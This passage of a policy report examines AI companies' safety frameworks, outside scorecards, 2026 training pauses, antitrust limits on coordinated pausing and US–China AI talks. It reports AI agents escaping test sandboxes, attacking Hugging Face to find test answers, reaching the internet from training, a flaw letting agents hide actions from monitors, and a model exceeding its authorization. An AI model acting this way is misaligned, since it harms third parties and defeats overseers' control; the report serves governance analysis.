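OpenAI had made an exception for careless rivals ten months before Anthropic did. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers what happens if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI presents this as a way to respond to changes at the frontier, and it sets itself four conditions:

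- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk depends on marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what others have already created. Suppose a rival's unguarded model makes ten attacks a year possible, and weaker filters at OpenAI would add one more. OpenAI could call that a small increase. But if five companies reasoned the same way, together they would add five attacks a year, and each could still truthfully call its own share small. Staying more protective than the rival doesn't solve this, because the least careful developer then determines how far everyone else can weaken their safeguards.

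Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to the most dangerous level of capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy resembles OpenAI's more than it first appears to, because it also lets the company cite marginal risk as a reason to go ahead. Anthropic must then publish an analysis of its competitors. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would at least let outsiders see when it had used its clause.

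### How outsiders have scored the companies

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have done nothing to protect its weights, or it may have done a lot without disclosing it, as security teams often do.

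At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By late 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published policies. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they set. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the company no longer commits to holding back in a close race.

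The newest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The table shows the grades of the top four companies and xAI.

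| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
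| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |

Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Mistral failed. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Alibaba did not answer the survey. More than a quarter of the indicators concern information sharing, so a secretive company can get a lower grade than its precautions deserve. Mistral, which releases open-weight models, objected that the method doesn't suit its approach.

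The index grades safety practices in general, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company broke a promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. These four companies also received the best overall grades. A count of broken promises would favor the companies that had promised least, because they had fewer promises to break.

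### Less time for testing

OpenAI published its 2025 framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Financial Times had reported that testers got only days with some newer models, compared with months for GPT-4. The reviews may be shorter partly because OpenAI now runs many tests automatically. But automated tests mostly check for known dangers, and people need time to find new ones.

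Anthropic also tests less often than it first promised. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had made teams test frequently instead of thoroughly, so the change may have improved the tests.

The best evidence that AI development is moving faster than testing comes from Anthropic's experience with biological risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic therefore supported a laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

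AI companies now release new versions quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in late 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. This pace alone doesn't show that competition has cut testing, because a new version may be only a small change that needs fewer tests. To find out, researchers would have to compare the testing time for each model with how close its rivals were at the time, and companies rarely publish testing times.

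### Models held back from the public

Companies have sometimes held back models they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, to only a handful of trusted organizations, because attackers could have used it to find security flaws. It later extended access to about 150 more organizations. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy covered cyberattacks, so this restraint seems to have come from the company's judgement at the time rather than from a promise.

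Two later restrictions were less voluntary, so they are poor evidence that companies restrain themselves. The US government blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners on June 12 and lifted the ban on June 30. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released the model to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

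A limited release also does little to slow the race, because the company can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. It protects the public from misuse but hides progress, which makes joint restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Do companies race to the top?

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. In its 2026 review, the company claimed partial success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and some companies added filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

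Other companies may have had their own reasons. The early text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* credits a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were already developing, and it also mentions new government policy proposals. Anthropic's rivals could have been responding to the same ideas and governments. The filters are better evidence of a race to the top than the documents are, because a company has to build and run them.

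Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. According to the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the Future of Life Institute worries that if the leading companies loosen their limits, others will feel pressure to do the same. In the online race experiment, players tended to match their rival's last move, whether it was safe or unsafe. OpenAI introduced its exception for careless rivals before Anthropic introduced its own, but the order alone doesn't show that Anthropic copied it.

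The record so far fits the view that developers are more likely to keep safety promises that don't slow them down. Anthropic kept its promise to add ASL-3 safeguards, which it could do while staying competitive, but dropped its promise to pause, which could have made it lose its position. If this pattern holds at other companies, a race to the top will produce better filters and longer reports but won't slow development.

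### Rivalry, cost or a change of mind

These retreats may have causes besides competition. In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic also cites ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. One example is a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, which the research organization RAND considers "currently not possible". A company with no competitors couldn't meet that standard either, but it could wait, whereas a company in a close race would fall behind if it did. This makes it hard to separate the effect of competition from the difficulty of the safeguards.

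A company may also change a commitment because it has learned something. In May 2025, the month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic decided that they didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

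In July 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research. A model would now cross it only if overall progress sped up dramatically, not merely if AI tools had kept progress from slowing down. Anthropic said the threshold was always meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The change is reasonable on those terms, but it makes the company's promises to delay less likely to ever apply.

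Internal documents could help show which reason mattered most. So could the case of a company that kept its promises while far ahead and dropped them once rivals caught up, but the leading American companies have been too close together to provide that comparison.

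## What happened when AI companies slowed down

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their work more than once. These cases give some idea of what a developer gives up by holding back and whether its rivals follow. The cases are few, and nearly every detail comes from the companies themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's first pause followed a July test of how well its models could break into computer systems. It gave a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they escaped by using a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine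 with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack that followed.

The more capable model helped harm another company before OpenAI had released it. Delaying the release would not have prevented this harm, so OpenAI had to slow down work inside the company.

### OpenAI's pauses

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately responded to the attack by shutting down research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it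 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

On August 7 OpenAI also said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Its safety policy required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later, on September 3. Outsiders didn't know the original release date, so they can't tell how long the slowdown delayed the model.

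The new safeguards may delay work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for break-ins and other misbehavior takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a company would have to give up about a sixth of that work to run the monitoring. Over a year, that is equivalent to pausing the monitored work for two months.

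On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to escape a supposedly closed training environment and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tested the defenses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found ways to get limited internet access through almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked.

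These 11 days exposed specific weaknesses that engineers could fix, though Cowen doubted that a pause would teach anyone much. The September escape also suggests that the August pause was too short, because the escape came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter security rules.

OpenAI decided for itself when its defenses were good enough. In a separate review, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

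OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. On August 31 it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's first pause came at about the same time, but each company was responding to its own incidents.

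Anthropic's delay of its next model by at least six weeks is a better test of restraint, because no incident forced it. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

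Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to areas such as alignment. If they stay there, the move could slow the company for longer than the delay.

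Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable until two weeks have passed, Lotz reports. The cost depends on how much the new model would have helped. If researchers could work *s* times as fast with it, they lose 14(1 − 1/*s*) days:

| Speed of research with the new model | Time lost to the wait |
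|---|---|
| 10 percent faster | 1.3 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days |

The rule therefore slows research only a little while new models help only slightly, but slows it more as AI takes over the research. If AI systems could build their successors in a week, a two-week wait could triple the time between generations. But Anthropic exempts safety and security research, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work counts as safety.

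### What rivals did meanwhile

No company is known to have paused in order to match another's pause.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What continued | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 | Smaller runs, other research, products | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents |
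| OpenAI, August 7 | Astra's possible hacking abilities | Some Astra training and tests | Released September 3; some work held back longer | Astra work that met the new security rules | No known match |
| Anthropic, August | Followed break-ins by its own models | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Product releases | OpenAI was already holding back some training |
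| OpenAI, September 20 | A model reached the internet during training | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests, products | Anthropic released Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Public release planned for October | Still held back on November 18 | Sales of other models | Google released Gemini 4 models |
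| Anthropic, November | None; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, products | OpenAI published proposals, not a delay |

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the AI industry in August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Other companies also had little chance to match OpenAI's first pause in training, which lasted two weeks, because OpenAI announced it only after it ended.

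Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and restricted access at first. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, when Neon came out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Anthropic wants to slow down.

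Google kept releasing models, but this doesn't show that it sped up to exploit its rivals' pauses. Developers start training models well before they release them, so Google had probably begun work on Neon before Anthropic decided on its delay. The timing of Google's next training runs would be better evidence, but outsiders can't see it. The companies that slowed down also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, two weeks after telling investors about the delay.

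Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how far a pause could set a developer back. At 14 points a year, a developer that stood still would fall behind by 0.4 points in 11 days, 0.5 in two weeks and 1.6 in six weeks. In late 2025 the leading American company was 2 points ahead of the second and 4 ahead of the third. OpenAI's pauses were therefore too short to change the order much, but a six-week pause by the leader could nearly close a 2-point gap. The companies probably lost less than this, because none of them stopped all its research.

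### Did the slower companies lose customers?

No sound public data show that a company lost customers because it slowed down. Anthropic's delay can't have affected sales much yet, because customers won't notice a late model until it would otherwise have come out.

A company's market share on a single day wouldn't settle the question either, because a rival's launch or a price cut can shift it. Researchers would need to follow the same customers for months and compare what they spent at the company that slowed down with what they spent at companies that hadn't. They would also have to separate the effect of a pause from that of the incident that prompted it, since some customers might leave OpenAI over its agents' attack on another company.

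Investors didn't seem worried about Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The delay had also been public in the share prospectus since October 26.

Holding back a finished model sets a company back more directly. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. He was defending his company's record and gave no sales figures. Anthropic is now withholding some newer models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. If customers who want those models buy from rivals instead, sales data could eventually show how much revenue Anthropic lost.

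### Did the pauses serve commercial ends?

Siegler mentions three cynical explanations for the summer's slowdown. The companies may want rules that keep competitors out, they may need to control their spending before selling shares, or they may have run out of computing power.

The last explanation is the hardest to rule out. A company short of chips might have to postpone a training run anyway and could then present the delay as a safety measure. To test this, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic did with the chips it had reserved for pretraining. If it used them mainly to serve paying customers, the commercial explanation would look stronger.

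The timing of Anthropic's share sale is also a reason for suspicion. The company raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a business risk, which was unlikely to attract buyers. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic may still have chosen the essay's date for publicity.

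OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the company had commercial reasons to stop, whatever its leaders thought about loss of control. Its agents had already attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority was also a defect that customers would have noticed.

A pause slows the race even if a company pauses for selfish reasons. But rivals can rely on such a pause only while it remains profitable for that company, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept the power to decide when their own pauses end.

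### The July statement and the September essay

In July, after OpenAI's incident but before the company first described the pause publicly, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

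The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They disagree about what should happen next. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Zhao warns that pacing works only if it is international and could make things worse if done badly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

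Schulman also says the statement helps create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that the others know it too. This could help rivals in a stag hunt trust each other. But signers give up little, and the statement binds no employer, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics accused the signers of virtue signaling and naivety about China.

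In his essay of September 12, Amodei asked companies to accept embedded evaluators, coordinate their pace and support international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

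OpenAI matched Amodei's pledge to let in evaluators, the part of his plan that slows a company least, since it can keep working as fast as before. Even this pledge has been hard to keep in full. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI suggest that even limited access can reveal problems a company has missed.

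In November, Amodei again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it did harm. With other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause by AI companies could look like a limit on output, because customers would get new models later. A company that breaks the law may have to pay its victims three times their losses.

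Safety may not be an adequate antitrust defense. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, holding that competitors can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would have to make a similar argument.

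European law can also forbid agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which deprived the public of cleaner cars, an AI pause might protect people, and EU law exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But the case shows that companies can break competition law without fixing prices.

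Companies can legally slow down at the same time if each decides independently. An understanding between them creates legal risk, and regulators might treat a public offer to pause if others do as an invitation to collude. This makes joint restraint harder, because such conditional promises could build trust in a stag hunt. The fear of retaliation that supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model also helps cartels keep prices high.

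A narrower agreement would be easier to defend. Developers could agree on a security standard, for example, and each decide for itself when it had met the standard. They could also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan.

A law requiring each company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement. American companies are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law. Reuters reported on September 9 that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI also says in *Our principles* that it expects periods in which it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Whether such cooperation is lawful could depend on how much of it the government requires.

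### A plan for pausing together

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop at the same time:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work.
3. Other developers are told about the danger and pause related work.
4. The developers study the danger and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

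Coordinated pausing would change the incentive to look for danger. A developer that finds a serious problem today may have to stop while its rivals continue. If its rivals had to stop too, it would lose less ground to them. But a developer might exaggerate a danger to hold up its rivals, and companies could disagree about which work is related to the danger and should be paused.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

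- **Voluntary pauses**, which rely on public pressure. These carry the least legal risk without a new law, because the companies make no agreement, but a rival can ignore them.
- **An agreement between developers**, which gives each more assurance but is the most exposed to competition law.
- **A shared auditor**, which tests every member's models and tells all of them to pause if one fails. The auditor could keep companies' secrets from each other, but its members would still have agreed to stop together.
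- **A legal duty** to run the tests and pause when a model fails. This gives the strongest assurance but needs a government willing to impose it.

If an agreement or law had required it, OpenAI's August 7 finding about Astra could have led Anthropic and Google to pause similar work until they had suitable safeguards. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but its rivals had not promised to stop.

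## What governments have done

The strongest of Alaga and Schuett's four schemes requires a government to make every developer under its laws stop at the same time, which no government has done. The United States and China have mostly issued statements and held talks, and the laws that bind developers in Europe and the American states deal more with disclosure and testing than with the speed of development.

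### Is there a race to superintelligence?

American officials say there is a race. The government's AI plan of July 2025 set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Eight months earlier, an advisory commission had urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

A 2017 Chinese government plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on the use of AI, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Neither plan sets a goal of building superintelligence first, though some Chinese companies do. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence in September 2025.

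Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford's AI Index. These figures leave out much of China's state funding. They are also weak evidence of how much Beijing wants to win the AI race, because a country that can't buy the best chips will spend less on them regardless.

Chinese companies have done best on price. The Brussels Times reports that DeepSeek charges $0.14 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with V4 Flash, while OpenAI charges $5 with GPT-5.5. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, the American share of tokens fell from around 70 percent to closer to 30 percent in a year. A company can win customers on price without having the most capable models.

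Talk of a race may also help to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which treats the rhetoric as a danger separate from those of racing and of winning. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to hurry and to distrust negotiations. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that claims of such a race helped American companies resist regulation.

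The stag hunt at the start of this report shows how words could have this effect. Restraint was the better choice for a party at least half sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose American officials are 60 percent sure that China will hold back, and a year of speeches about the race lowers that to 40 percent. They now do better by racing, even though China's behavior hasn't changed. Chinese officials see the Americans speed up and become less sure of American restraint, so the race described in the speeches becomes real.

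In the 1950s, the United States built up its missiles in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist, which shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. It is harder to show that this has happened with AI, because real rivalry would produce the same rhetoric and spending. China and the United States are plainly competing over chips, customers and military uses. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is directing a rush to superintelligence, though a secret program might leave little evidence.

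### Controls on chips

The most forceful government action to slow AI development targets another country's developers. Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they built up their own supply.

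Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. That week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

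China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It had some leverage, because the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

American export controls on chips slow China's AI development without its agreement. They don't limit American developers, and they give China a reason to build a chip industry outside American control. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of enforcing any later deal.

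### From nuclear decisions to an incident channel

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the understanding, but neither accepted inspections. The agreement required little of either side, since no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without permission.

The talks broadened in September 2026. During trade consultations that month, the two sides discussed AI in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the talks. Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to continue this dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

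*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called it AI and promised the exchange "in November". Both governments committed to discussing risks and benefits, but neither announcement mentions a limit on what anyone may build.

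An alert channel is only useful if both sides know when to use it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked several American specialists what should trigger a warning:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
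- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything touching nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

If the attack on Hugging Face had targeted a Chinese company instead, it would probably have led to a call to Beijing under Triolo's rule, but might not have under Chan's. Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it learns of them and can pass on a warning.

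The Chinese side was thinking about similar details. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators had run short of time in September and left specific problems for November. It listed three topics. The first was a shared scale of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. The third was bringing more countries into the discussion.

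In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

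### What November produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He said that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first description could cover a single drone strike, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign.

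VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. Xi's published remarks, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but don't mention weapons. Neither government has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack, a question raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Nor has either explained how it would know if the other had broken the rule. The 2024 understanding covered less but was firmer, because both governments put it in writing.

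*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that China and the United States had confirmed a separate AI dialogue for November 27. Neither government is known to have published a result, and it isn't clear that the meeting took place on that date. The officials preparing it were working within the trade negotiations, so if the dispute over chips ends the trade truce, which runs out on January 10, 2027, the AI talks could end too.

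Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported on by VOA that September's modest results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can bear. He said talks are complicated because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first topic on the agenda to directly affect the speed of development. If both countries required the same month of tests, neither country's companies would fall behind by doing them.

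### Why neither government will slow down

Trump has rejected slowing AI development, arguing that the United States would lose its lead. He turned down calls for international cooperation on AI in his September speech to the UN General Assembly, and posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also called for watching the technology carefully. The Indian Express reports that he would rely on the Justice Department to rein in AI companies if necessary. Prosecutors can punish companies for breaking existing laws, but none of those laws requires companies to develop their models more slowly.

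Xi has a different reason to refuse. In his September essay, Amodei called for international cooperation on pacing, but also for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, so that democracies would keep a lead "as large as possible". According to the Brussels Times, Beijing saw this as a plan to freeze the race while America was ahead. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook.

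Some arithmetic supports Beijing's reading. Suppose China trails by 8 points on Epoch AI's index and both countries advance by 14 points a year, which puts China about seven months behind. If both halve their speed, the gap is still 8 points, but China is now nearly 14 months behind. If chip controls then hold China to 5 points a year while the United States advances by 7, the gap grows by 2 points every year. Chinese officials could therefore turn down that offer even if they believed everything Amodei says about loss of control.

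The plan's two halves therefore conflict. A larger lead lets American companies slow down alone for longer without being overtaken, as Amodei intends, but it also makes a joint slowdown less attractive to China. The Brussels Times adds that China may benefit from waiting in one respect, because it is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A limit agreed now would constrain China just as that advantage began to matter.

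The best reply is that China would have no advantage to protect if both sides lost control of the race. Whether this persuades China's leaders depends on how likely they think such a disaster is. Xi's repeated calls for human control don't show how likely they think it is, because China gives up nothing by making them.

### Summits and the United Nations

Larger meetings have produced more signatures than obligations. None of the statements and bodies in the table legally requires a developer to slow down.

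| Forum | Who took part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and support for a scientific report on the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A smaller group of governments, and 16 companies | The companies' voluntary promise to publish safety policies |
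| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China; the United States and Britain refused | A statement on open and inclusive AI, with little on catastrophic risk |
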